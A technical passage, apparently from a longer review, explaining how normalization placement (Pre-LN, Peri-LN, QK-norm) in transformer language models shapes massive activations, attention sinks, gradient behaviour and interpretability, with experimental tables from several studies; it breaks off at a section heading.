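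Experiments that change the architecture give mixed results. SiameseNorm periodically normalizes the main stream to keep its size stable. *SiameseNorm* (2026) reports that removing a layer from a trained SiameseNorm model raised the loss more than removing one from a Pre-LN model, which suggests that SiameseNorm layers contribute more. Figliolia and Millidge's NAG stores the stream's norm separately and lets each module change only the direction. It trained to a lower loss than standard transformers, with the largest gains in the deepest models. The stream's norm was up to 120 times larger in the standard models than in NAG.

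However, *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested a Pre-LN variant that slows the growth by scaling down the norm's output in deeper layers. This didn't make models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters use their later layers more, but starting with a shallow model and adding layers during training did. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes the growth as a learned code for depth rather than a defect, because the gains of the feed-forward norms grow and rotate systematically from layer to layer.

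Similar states at different depths don't prove that layers are idle either. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) defines a measure that equals the number of layers L if the states after different layers are unrelated, and 1 if they are identical. Even if every layer added something completely new, the measure would be only 2L/(L+1), or 1.94 for 32 layers, because each state contains all the earlier updates. In 15 of 16 models, the measured value was 20 to 44 percent below 2L/(L+1), largely because the updates of different layers are correlated.

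Gahtan and colleagues had to check whether the first token was distorting their results. In Llama-3.1-8B, its vector peaks at about 310 times the normal length after only two layers, a jump too abrupt for gradual accumulation to produce.

### An early feed-forward module amplifies one direction

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these jumps, which they call spikes, in seven Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward module of the second layer creates them. Like most recent language models, it uses a design called SwiGLU, which has two input matrices instead of one:

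$$F(h)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot(W_{\text{up}}h)\big).$$

Here h is the normalized vector, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. For the tokens that spike, SiLU has almost no effect, so the module multiplies one linear function of h by another. Each output channel k is then approximately a quadratic function of h, $h^{\top}S_kh$, where the symmetric matrix $S_k$ depends only on the weights.

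In most channels, $S_k$ has no exceptional eigenvalue. In the few channels that spike, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is orders of magnitude larger than the others. If s is the corresponding unit eigenvector and θ the angle between h and s, the output is

$$F(h)_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2=\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta ,$$

because the norm has set the length of h to √d. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, cos²θ averages 1/4,096 for a random direction, so the output for a random vector averages $\lambda_k$. A vector that points exactly along s produces 4,096 times as much. The spiking channels share almost the same s, which explains why they spike together and why their values keep nearly fixed ratios.

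The first token's vector ends up close to s because of the attention mask. This token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it a weight of one, and the attention output is its own normalized vector multiplied by a matrix that is the same for every prompt. Training can shape this matrix to turn almost any token's vector towards s. Later tokens receive a mixture of values that depends on the preceding text.

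To test how general this is, Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every token in the vocabulary in first position. In all seven models, more than 98 percent of the tokens produced a spike there, but they rarely did at later positions.

| Model | Vocabulary size | Share that spikes in first position |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 99.65% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32,000 | 99.65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 99.77% |
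| Qwen2.5 7B | 152,064 | 98.40% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 152,064 | 98.40% |
| Qwen3 8B | 151,936 | 99.93% |
| Qwen3 14B | 151,936 | 99.93% |

Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed since initialization. Full stops and line breaks can also spike at later positions, because in many early-layer heads they attend mostly to themselves, much like the first token, which can attend only to itself.

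Because the stream is a plain sum, a spike stays until another module cancels it. In the middle layers, the values that modules add to the spiking channels are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the spike. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward module of layer 31, the second-to-last layer, then cancels the spike by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The other six models show the same pattern, though in some of them several modules together cancel the spike. In Qwen3 8B, the spike appears in layer 7 of 36.

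### From a spike to an attention sink

The norm at the input of each module removes nearly all the information from a spiking token. Take two four-channel vectors, (1000, 1, −1, 1) and (800, −3, 2, 5). Their last three channels have nothing in common: the vectors (1, −1, 1) and (−3, 2, 5) are perpendicular. The root mean squares are about 500.0 and 400.0, so with gains of one, RMSNorm returns

$$(2.000,\;0.002,\;-0.002,\;0.002)\quad\text{and}\quad(2.000,\;-0.007,\;0.005,\;0.012).$$

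Both are almost exactly (2, 0, 0, 0). In a real model with several spiking channels, the result has several large entries, but the ratios between them are fixed, so the result is nearly the same for every spiking token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured cosine similarities close to 1 between spiking tokens in Llama 2 7B after the spike had formed. Before the spike, the same tokens differed from each other.

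A head computes a token's key by multiplying the normalized vector by a key matrix. If only a few channels of the vector are large, the key is a fixed combination of the matching rows of that matrix, whatever the token or the prompt. The head can therefore learn queries that give a high logit with this key. If the first token's logit is 6 higher than those of 63 other tokens, which are all equal, the softmax gives the first token a weight of $e^6/(e^6+63)$, or about 86 percent. In heads without a sink, the queries lie closer to the ordinary keys, and attention depends on the text.

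The value vector of a spiking token is also nearly constant, so strong attention to it adds roughly the same vector to the output each time. Sun, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in LLaMA2-7B, where the first token and the first full stop each contributed nearly the same vector to every token that attended to them. A high attention weight on the first token therefore doesn't mean that the head is reading information about that word.

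### Removing spikes and sinks separately

To test whether spikes and sinks can occur without each other, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters. They report a training length of 100 billion tokens, but their listed settings (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) give 10 billion. The next table compares four normalization designs. The team measured the sink ratio as Gu and colleagues did, but counted sinks at any position in the first half of the sequence.

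| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Peri-LN | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Norm on queries and keys, plus norm on the block output | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh (DyT) | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Peri-LN reduced the largest activation by 86 percent and left the sink ratio almost unchanged. It normalizes each module's output, which limits how much one module can add to the stream and makes it difficult to create a spike in one step. DyT squashes each channel separately, so one large channel can't shrink the others to almost nothing. The DyT model still used the first token as a sink, and did so more often than the Pre-LN model. Sinks therefore don't require massive activations, although Pre-LN models use massive activations to form them. The four perplexities are close, and the results don't include the variation between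 repeated runs, so they don't show that any design predicts text better than the others.

Other changes to the Pre-LN model affected spikes and sinks in different ways.

| Change to the Pre-LN model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Gate for each channel, computed from the current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate for each head, computed from the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
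| One gate per token for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Learned gate for each head that ignores the input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| GeLU instead of SwiGLU in feed-forward modules | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Attention modules in place of all feed-forward modules | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
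| Loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Gated attention multiplies attention outputs by learned factors, which can switch a head off for a particular token. Ordinary attention can't do this directly because its weights always add up to one. Instead, a head can send its attention to the first token, called an attention sink, which produces nearly the same harmless output each time. Gates almost eliminated sinks when they depended on the current vector and could act on each head separately. A fixed gate had little effect, which supports the idea that sinks adjust heads to the input.

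Gates don't remove massive activations from every architecture. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied models in which most layers use linear attention, a method that needs less compute and summarizes earlier tokens in a fixed-size state. In their own training runs, gates on the full-attention layers made the spikes much smaller but didn't eliminate them. The Qwen3.5 models, which have such gates, still have spikes.

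Context length affected sinks too. Sinks let a head ignore distant tokens when only nearby words matter. When the loss covered only tokens preceded by at least a thousand others, the sink ratio fell to 13 percent, yet the largest activation grew tenfold. Sun, Canziani and colleagues don't explain the increase, but the result shows that spikes can be very large in a model with few sinks.

The GeLU result means that spikes don't require SwiGLU. Models without nonlinear feed-forward modules also had spikes, though smaller ones that built up over several layers. The results for small heads are harder to interpret, because smaller heads also reduced attention's total capacity. With total capacity held constant, the sink ratio still rose from 11.0 percent with 8 dimensions per head to 52.1 percent with 256. Fixed keys probably need enough dimensions to be separable from ordinary keys.

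Sink ratios also depend on how well training goes. At the lowest of five learning rates, perplexity was 11.8 and the sink ratio was 18.6 percent. At a learning rate eight times higher, perplexity was 10.0 and the sink ratio was 51.5 percent. A lower sink ratio can therefore be a sign of poor training.

### How massive activations grow during training

Weight decay had the clearest effect on the size of spikes. Without it, the largest activation was more than three times as high, while the sink ratio fell and perplexity got slightly worse. Such growth does little harm partly because, once a channel dominates a token's vector, making it larger hardly changes the normalized result. In the earlier example, raising 1,000 to 10,000 changes the first entry of the output by less than 0.00001.

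McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, followed this growth in their own 51-million-parameter model and in saved checkpoints of the Pythia models. They describe a balance between the loss gradient, which increases the weights that write to a channel, and weight decay, which shrinks them in proportion to their size. When they increased the weight decay coefficient λ, the massive activation peaked earlier and lower. Its maximum was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling λ would roughly halve the peak.

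They also continued training from a checkpoint near the peak, with and without weight decay. The typical size of activations kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11 percent with it, even at a constant learning rate. The massive activation levelled off rather than falling at a constant learning rate, so the evidence for a later decline is stronger for activations in general than for the largest one. A rise followed by a decline would fit the 7B results, where doubling the training tokens halved the largest activation.

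The raw gradients on the large channels were far too small to balance the decay. Adam balances it by rescaling small but persistent gradients into much larger steps.

Chance largely determines which channels become massive. Three Pythia-410m models that differed only in their random seed shared none of their top three sink channels. In one of them, the eventual top three were in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Channel numbers such as 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B are therefore specific to one training run, and researchers have to find the corresponding channels again in each new model.

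### Disagreement about their function

To test what massive activations do, Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero in a trained LLaMA2-7B model, only at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity became infinite, and average accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95 to 36.75 percent. Setting the same activations to their average values left accuracy at 68.94 percent. Performance therefore depends on the activations being present but not on how they vary between inputs, so they work like a bias, a constant that a network adds regardless of the input. When they gave each attention head of a small GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value, the model performed equally well without massive activations.

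Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the activations an artefact of the Pre-LN design. This is compatible with the implicit-bias account, because a trained Llama model can fail without its spikes even if a model with a different architecture would never have needed them. The hybrid models that Su and colleagues studied also rely on spikes, and the spikes are closely tied to attention. In models with few full-attention layers, spikes rise just before each of these layers and fade afterwards. With more full-attention layers, they last from one to the next, as in ordinary transformers. Deleting the four largest values before every full-attention layer reduced average accuracy by 21.9 to 63.6 percent relative to normal operation.

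Attention sinks are only part of what the affected channels do. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) clamped the three most extreme channels to zero or to their median after every layer. The table shows the loss and the average share of attention on the first token.

| Model | First-token attention, before → after | Loss, before → after |
|---|---|---|
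| GPT-2 small | 0.547 → 0.550 | 3.8 → 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 → 0.713 | 3.4 → 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 → 0.049 | 3.2 → 14.1 |

In Llama-3-8B, clamping removed the sink but hardly changed each token's attention to itself and to the previous token. GPT-2 and Pythia kept their sinks but were badly damaged, so their large channels must have some other function. Clamping random channels raised the loss by at most 0.18. Li suggests that models with RMSNorm and rotary position encoding (which rotates queries and keys according to position) route the sink through these channels, while LayerNorm models produce it elsewhere. With only three models and eight text sequences, the test can't isolate which architectural difference matters. Clamping a channel in every layer at all positions is also much harsher than changing a few values once.

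Another explanation, proposed in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026), is that massive activations regulate gradients during training. Many later tokens read the value of a sink token, so their gradients all flow back to it. A norm divides the gradient by the root mean square of its input, and a massive activation makes this number large, which shrinks the gradient at the sink token. The paper tests this explanation with V-scale, a modification that weakens the gradient through the value vectors. V-scale greatly reduced massive activations but left the sinks in place, as the explanation predicts.

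Gated attention is less useful for deciding between the accounts, because *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gates in Pythia-410M reduced sinks, the gradients flowing to them and massive activations together. McClendon and colleagues confirmed that the gradient at the sink token is inversely proportional to that token's root mean square. But removing the largest channel from their small model changed the root mean square by only about 5 percent, so the gradient explanation accounts for the length of the sink token's vector but not for why that length is concentrated in a few channels.

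*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali et al., 2026) argues that large activations protect a model against small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. A network with ReLU-like functions computes a different linear function when a vector crosses certain boundaries. If one channel dominates the vector, it can push the vector far from these boundaries, so a small change is less likely to move it across one. During the training of Pythia 1.4B, the model's largest activations and its resistance to changes in token embeddings increased together.

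They also set the largest activations to zero and measured what share of predictions stayed the same under attack. In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, the share fell from 59.4 to 2.0 percent, but only to 57.3 percent when they removed random activations instead. Removing the largest activations also reduced ordinary accuracy from 63.5 to 26.0 percent, so part of the lost stability may reflect general damage to the model.

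The theory behind this argument leaves out attention and normalization. In a Pre-LN model, normalization keeps every entry a module receives at or below √d before the gain is applied, however large the spike in the residual stream. The large values in their GPT and Pythia models also appear at every token, so by the usual definitions they are closer to outlier features than to massive activations. Fahradyan and colleagues acknowledge that LLaMA2 doesn't have this pattern and leave its robustness to future work. The 7B experiments measured perplexity, not resistance to attack, so they don't resolve the question either. A direct test would attack Pre-LN and Peri-LN models that differ only in normalization.

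## Peri-LN: normalizing sublayer outputs in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2

A Pre-LN module can add a vector of any size to the residual stream, which is how one early module can create a massive activation. Peri-LN puts a second norm on the module's output, so every module adds a vector of limited size. Google's Gemma models have used this design since Gemma 2. The Allen Institute for AI's fully open OLMo 2 models use a variant that normalizes only the outputs. In published comparisons, Peri-LN trains more reliably than Pre-LN, at a similar or lower loss. The second norm makes it harder to measure what a single attention head contributes.

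### How the second norm limits growth

With a gain of one, the output norm returns a vector whose mean square is 1, whatever the module computed. Kim and colleagues describe the resulting growth of the stream's variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_{l+1})\approx\mathrm{Var}(x_l)+\beta_0 ,$$

where $\beta_0$ is the nearly constant variance of a normalized output. The variance therefore grows in proportion to depth. If the embedding also has a mean square of 1, a model with 64 sublayers ends with a mean square of 65, or a root mean square of about 8.

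This estimate assumes that each update is roughly perpendicular to the stream. If all 64 updates pointed the same way as the embedding, their lengths would add instead of their squares, and the root mean square would reach 65. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, prove a bound that covers this worst case. For an input $X_0$ with n tokens and d channels, and a model with D layers of two sublayers each, the average magnitude of the final entries satisfies

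$$\mathrm{mean}\,|X_D|\;\le\;\frac{\|X_0\|_F}{\sqrt{nd}}+2D\,(\gamma_{\max}+\beta_{\max}),$$

where the first term is the root mean square of the input, and $\gamma_{\max}$ and $\beta_{\max}$ are the largest gain and bias in any output norm. The magnitude grows at most linearly with depth and the variance at most quadratically, which is a looser limit than Kim and colleagues' linear estimate.

The second norm also limits how much each sublayer can change a single channel. With 4,096 channels and gains of one, each update can change a channel by at most 64, the same limit that Post-LN sets for values in the whole stream. Reaching a value of 2,622, like the one in LLaMA2-7B, would take at least 41 sublayers writing to the same channel. Larger gains relax this limit, and the Peri-LN model in the 7B comparison still had a largest activation of 520.

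### Gradients when a hidden activation is massive

Kim and colleagues also derive what a massive activation inside the last feed-forward module does to the gradient. Let h be the module's hidden vector, W the second weight matrix and a = hW the module's output (leaving out the bias). For a single weight $W_{ij}$, their results are

$$\text{Pre-LN: }\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial W_{ij}}=h_i\,(p_j-y_j),$$

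$$\text{Peri-LN: }\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|\le\frac{4\gamma\sqrt d\,\|h\|}{\|a\|},\qquad \text{Post-LN: }\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|\le\frac{4\gamma\sqrt d\,\|h\|}{\|x+a\|},$$

where p contains the predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. If h becomes a thousand times larger, the Pre-LN gradient can grow a thousandfold. In Peri-LN, a grows by the same factor as h, so the ratio doesn't change. In Post-LN the denominator also contains the stream x, and Kim and colleagues argue that a very large x could make the gradient vanish.

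The derivation is more convincing for Peri-LN than for Pre-LN or Post-LN. It omits the final norm that Pre-LN models normally have and feeds the last stream vector directly into the softmax. With that norm, the Pre-LN gradient would have a bound of the same form as the Post-LN one, and a massive h alone couldn't make it explode. In Post-LN, x has just come out of a norm, so it can't be very large unless the gains are large.

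Measurements on trained models are better evidence. In Kim and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter models, earlier layers had larger gradients in Pre-LN at initialization and smaller gradients in Post-LN at the end of training. Peri-LN gradients were fairly even across layers at both times. Spikes in gradient size were common in Pre-LN at every learning rate and rare in Peri-LN. Lengthening the warm-up from 10 to 30 percent of training didn't make the Pre-LN spikes less frequent.

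### Training as a control problem

Kan and colleagues study stability using optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal. They treat depth as time, the residual stream as the system's state, and each module's output as the control that changes that state. Training then means choosing controls that bring the final state close to its target.

In Pre-LN, the loss depends only on the final state, so it doesn't penalize a large update that later updates cancel. The usual conditions for an optimum then fail to hold, and solutions can have arbitrarily large updates. Weight decay restores these conditions, but the bound on the final activations still grows exponentially with depth $D$, in proportion to $(1+C)^D$, where $C$ depends on the strength of the decay. In Peri-LN, the output norm confines every update to the surface of an ellipsoid whose shape depends on the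 gains, which leads to the linear bound above.

Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by one term per sublayer, and each term depends on how sensitive that sublayer's module is to its input. Kan and colleagues also find that this sensitivity grows with the size of the module's activations in Pre-LN but doesn't depend on their size in Peri-LN.

These theorems describe what an optimal Pre-LN model could look like rather than the models that training usually produces. When Kan and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL with well-tuned weight decay, growth stayed below the exponential bound. They also trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture five times in each setting, for 20,000 steps per run, and counted the runs that diverged.

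| Design | Diverged with weight decay | Diverged without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Peri-LN | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| No normalization | 5 of 5 | not reported |

In longer runs with hyperparameters tuned for Pre-LN, Pre-LN and Peri-LN reached almost the same validation loss at the two larger sizes (2.90 and 2.91 with 774 million parameters, 2.88 and 2.89 with 1.5 billion). At 124 million parameters, Pre-LN training was unstable and reached a loss of only 5.43, against 3.12 for Peri-LN, but multiplying every module's output by 0.1 lowered the Pre-LN loss to 3.13. Peri-LN with the same factor had the lowest loss at all three sizes, by 0.01 to 0.03. Pre-LN models can therefore get some of Peri-LN's stability from smaller updates.

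### Experiments with up to 3.2 billion parameters

Kim and colleagues report a clearer advantage in loss. They trained Llama-style models of three sizes on 30 billion tokens each, with five random seeds per design, and tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.005. Pre-LN did best at 0.002, so they used that rate for Pre-LN and Peri-LN and tuned Post-LN separately. The table shows loss on web text and average accuracy (%) on five benchmarks. Both averages exclude runs that diverged.

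| Parameters | Design | Loss | Benchmark average | Diverged seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | Post-LN | 7.46 | 42.45 | 0 of 5 |
| 400 million | Pre-LN | 3.43 | 49.69 | 2 of 5 |
| 400 million | Peri-LN | 3.34 | 51.57 | 0 of 5 |
| 1.5 billion | Post-LN | 5.38 | 45.49 | 1 of 5 |
| 1.5 billion | Pre-LN | 3.29 | 53.71 | 0 of 5 |
| 1.5 billion | Peri-LN | 3.18 | 56.55 | 0 of 5 |
| 3.2 billion | Post-LN | 4.43 | 46.45 | 0 of 5 |
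| 3.2 billion | Pre-LN | 3.20 | 56.69 | 3 of 5 |
| 3.2 billion | Peri-LN | 3.11 | 58.56 | 0 of 5 |

The Post-LN models trained very badly. Their loss of 7.46 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,700, compared with about 31 for Pre-LN. Other teams have trained Post-LN models that came much closer to Pre-LN, so these runs can't show how Peri-LN compares with a well-tuned Post-LN model.

Peri-LN also reduced the variation between seeds. At 1.5 billion parameters, where no Pre-LN or Peri-LN run diverged, the standard deviation averaged about 1.3 points per benchmark for Pre-LN and 0.4 for Peri-LN. Much of the gap in average scores comes from weak Pre-LN runs. The best Pre-LN seeds at the three sizes scored 51.3, 55.6 and 57.9 percent, each within one point of the Peri-LN average.

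This helps reconcile the results with the nearly equal losses that Kan and colleagues found, since a Pre-LN run that goes well performs almost as well as a Peri-LN run. A learning rate at which three of five seeds diverge may also be too high for a fair test of Pre-LN. However, Peri-LN had the lower loss at every learning rate in the sweep, so the choice of rate is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

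### Growth and direction of the stream

Kim and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia samples through their models to see how the residual stream changes during training. At initialization, the variance of the Pre-LN stream grew roughly linearly with depth. During training, the growth became exponential and the values became extremely large. The variance stayed almost constant in Post-LN and rose moderately in Peri-LN.

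In the 400-million-parameter models, the direction of the residual stream after training was most similar across layers in Pre-LN. In Peri-LN, the learned gains of the output norms started near 1 and diverged with depth, which let the model adjust how much each layer contributed.

The second norm improves stability even when these gains are fixed at 1. Models with fixed gains still had fewer gradient spikes and a lower loss than Pre-LN models, and learning the gains lowered the loss only slightly further. With fixed gains, however, deeper layers contributed less to the stream, which fits the 1/√k rule for updates of equal length. Later layers therefore need larger gains to change the stream's direction as much as earlier ones.

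### What Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 normalize

*Gemma 2* (2024) reports applying RMSNorm to the input and output of every attention and feed-forward module to stabilize training. The paper tests several other design choices, including depth and the type of attention, but includes no experiment on the output norm.

OLMo 2 doesn't normalize the inputs of its modules at all. As Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, explain, the team moved the norm from the input, where the previous OLMo model had it, to the output:

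$$h=x+\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{Attention}(x)),\qquad x_{\text{next}}=h+\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{MLP}(h)).$$

Kim et al. and Kan et al. both classify OLMo 2 as Peri-LN, but by the definition used here it has only half of the design, because it normalizes sublayer outputs but not inputs. QK-norm partly compensates for the missing input norm, but it doesn't apply to the values, so a token with a longer residual stream vector contributes proportionally more to the tokens that attend to it. The feed-forward module also receives the stream unnormalized.

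Walsh and colleagues measured stability with a spike score, the percentage of steps at which the gradient's size is at least seven standard deviations from its recent average. Moving the norm and adding QK-norm together lowered the score from 0.108 to 0.069, but neither change gave good results alone. Kim and colleagues found that OLMo 2-style models were about as stable as full Peri-LN models and had a similar loss, though Peri-LN did slightly better at the two smaller sizes.

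### One more divisor for every head

Peri-LN keeps the plain sum of Pre-LN, so researchers need to freeze only the final norm to estimate what a whole attention module adds directly to an output logit. A single head is harder to isolate. If head i produces $o_i$, the layer adds

$$\gamma\odot\frac{o_1+o_2+\dots+o_H}{r},\qquad r=\mathrm{RMS}(o_1+o_2+\dots+o_H),$$

to the stream. The divisor r depends on all H heads together, so researchers have to freeze two norms to credit one head. Individual neurons in a feed-forward module share a divisor in the same way.

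Suppose a layer has two heads and the stream has four channels. The first head produces (2, 0, 0, 0) and the second (0, 2, 0, 0). Their sum has a root mean square of 1.41, so with gains of one the layer adds (1.41, 1.41, 0, 0). Without the second head, the root mean square is 1 and the layer adds (2, 0, 0, 0). Removing the second head therefore increases the first head's contribution by 41 percent, although the two heads write to different channels. A calculation with the divisor frozen at 1.41 would not include this increase.

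The error is small when many heads contribute about equally. With 32 perpendicular outputs of equal length, removing one changes the divisor by less than 2 percent. But if one head supplies 90 percent of the squared length, removing it makes every other head's contribution about three times as large.

Peri-LN also makes the length of a module's output much less informative. In Pre-LN, a module can leave a token almost unchanged by producing a vector close to zero, but in Peri-LN the output norm scales even a very small vector up to the standard length. The module can still make its update smaller by concentrating its output in channels with low gains, but researchers can no longer take a large update as a sign that the module responded strongly to the token.

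Indirect effects pass through even more norms. If a head's output affects the logits through one later module, the path in Pre-LN crosses that module's input norm and the final norm. In Peri-LN it crosses four norms, because it also includes the output norms of both modules. Each additional module adds one norm to the path in Pre-LN and two in Peri-LN.

The gains of the output norms cause less trouble, although researchers can't fold them into neighbouring weights. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) notes that in Gemma 2 folding works only for the final norm and the norms before each module. An output norm divides before it applies its gain, so moving the gain into the preceding matrix would change the divisor. As in Post-LN, no single matrix follows the norm to absorb its gain. But the gain is the same for every token, so a researcher can multiply each head's contribution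 by it.

### Where sparse autoencoders read Gemma's activations

The second norm also forces a choice on anyone who trains sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few dictionary directions, which researchers read as features. Gemma Scope is a collection of more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2. Lieberum and colleagues trained them at three places in a layer:

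| Activation | Position relative to the output norm |
|---|---|
| Outputs of all attention heads, joined into one vector | Before the norm, and before the matrix that maps them to the stream |
| Feed-forward output | After the norm |
| Residual stream at the end of the layer | After the normalized output has joined the stream |

At the attention site the heads are still separate, so researchers can see which heads a feature draws on. To find out what the feature adds to the residual stream, they have to apply the output matrix and then the norm, with its divisor held fixed. A feed-forward feature adds its own direction directly to the stream, but researchers have to work back through the norm to trace it to neurons.

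Output norms don't bring all activations to one scale. Lieberum and colleagues found that the typical length of activation vectors could differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, and they rescaled the activations at each site by a constant before training the SAEs. They also left out the special token at the start of each text, where many models have massive activations, so the SAEs may not represent those activations well.

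McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used the same three sites for Gemma 3. They also trained transcoders for every layer, which approximate a feed-forward module's output from its input, taken from the stream just after the input norm. They note that the direct connections between features of two transcoders become linear once attention patterns are fixed. Linearity also requires freezing the later module's input norm.

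## QK-norm: normalizing queries and keys inside attention

QK-norm limits the size of attention logits by normalizing every query and key before their dot product. A norm on the module's output, as in Peri-LN, limits only what attention adds to the residual stream. Models with QK-norm train stably at much higher learning rates, but they are harder to analyze because the weights alone no longer determine how large a head's logits are.

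### How attention logits get out of control

An attention logit depends on the lengths of the query and the key and on the angle θ between them:

$$\frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt{d_k}}=\frac{\|q\|\,\|k\|\cos\theta}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

Doubling both the query and key weights quadruples every logit. The table shows how attention changes for one query with three keys when the weights double twice. Entropy measures how evenly the head spreads its attention. The last column shows how much the largest attention weight changes per unit change in its own logit.

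| Logits | Attention weights | Entropy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 8, 4, 0 | 0.982, 0.018, 0.0003 | 0.09 | 0.018 |
| 32, 16, 0 | almost 1, 0.0000001, almost 0 | 0.000002 | 0.0000001 |

In the last row the softmax is saturated, so the head attends to a single token. The gradient can hardly correct this because small changes to the logits have almost no effect. Zhai and colleagues named this attention entropy collapse in 2023, and training often diverges when it happens.

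The growth can also reinforce itself. Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, point out that the update to a query is a weighted combination of keys, so long keys cause large changes to the queries, and the reverse. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, write the change in the logits L over one training step as

$$\Delta L\approx\frac{Q\,(\Delta K)^{\top}+(\Delta Q)\,K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

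where Q and K contain the queries and keys. The longer these already are, the more a step of a given size changes the logits. At a learning rate of 0.03, one of their models with about 1 billion parameters was unstable, but lowering the rate for the query and key weights alone fixed the problem.

### The formula and its early history

Henry and colleagues proposed QK-norm in 2020. Three years later, Dehghani and colleagues at Google ran into growing logits while training ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, and solved the problem by applying LayerNorm to the queries and keys. Recent language models mostly use the RMSNorm form:

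$$\text{logit}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\left(\gamma_q\odot\frac{q}{\mathrm{RMS}(q)}\right)\cdot\left(\gamma_k\odot\frac{k}{\mathrm{RMS}(k)}\right).$$

With all gains at 1, the normalized query and key both have length $\sqrt{d_k}$, so the logit is $\sqrt{d_k}\cos\theta$. In a head with 64 dimensions, it can't exceed 8. A token with a logit of 8 gets 75 percent of the attention if 999 other tokens have logits of zero. To focus more sharply than this, the head has to learn larger gains. In general, the logit can't exceed $\sqrt{d_k}$ times the largest query gain times the largest key gain.

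Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, showed that small models without QK-norm also diverge at high learning rates. They trained language models of many sizes at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Without QK-norm, the highest safe rate fell as the models grew. With it, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at a rate of 0.3. The logits had grown because queries and keys got longer, not because they became better aligned, and QK-norm prevents growth of this kind.

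The growth was regular enough that Wortsman and colleagues could use the logits of smaller models to predict that a larger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, and a training run confirmed this. They also found that normalizing each head separately worked better than normalizing all heads together.

QK-norm doesn't prevent every failure. In models with QK-norm but no weight decay, the output logits drifted towards very negative values late in training, and Wortsman and colleagues needed a separate penalty on them to stop this.

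### Gains can still grow

The gains are learned, so the limit on the logits can rise during training. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) reports an experiment in which every gain started at 2. By the end of training the average gain had fallen, but the largest had roughly doubled. In a head with 64 dimensions, the limit would rise from 32 to 128 if the largest query and key gains both doubled.

This growth can be dangerous and hard to notice. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik et al., 2026) describes it in a transformer that makes predictions from tabular data. Without QK-norm, the scale of the attention logits grew until the gradient and the loss suddenly jumped. With QK-norm, the gains and another learned scale kept growing while the loss looked almost flat, and the gradient rose only later. Training was stable after the team removed the gains and kept one learned scale per head, with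 weight decay to limit its growth.

Qu and colleagues suspect a feedback loop through the residual stream. When a head averages many value vectors, they partly cancel, so sharper attention can produce a longer output vector. If that output lowers the loss, training tends to sharpen attention further. An extra norm on the attention output, as in Peri-LN, also stabilized their models but reduced accuracy in short tests. They haven't tested the loop directly, and their evidence comes from tabular models rather than language models.

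### Two alternatives: QK-Clip and smaller learning rates

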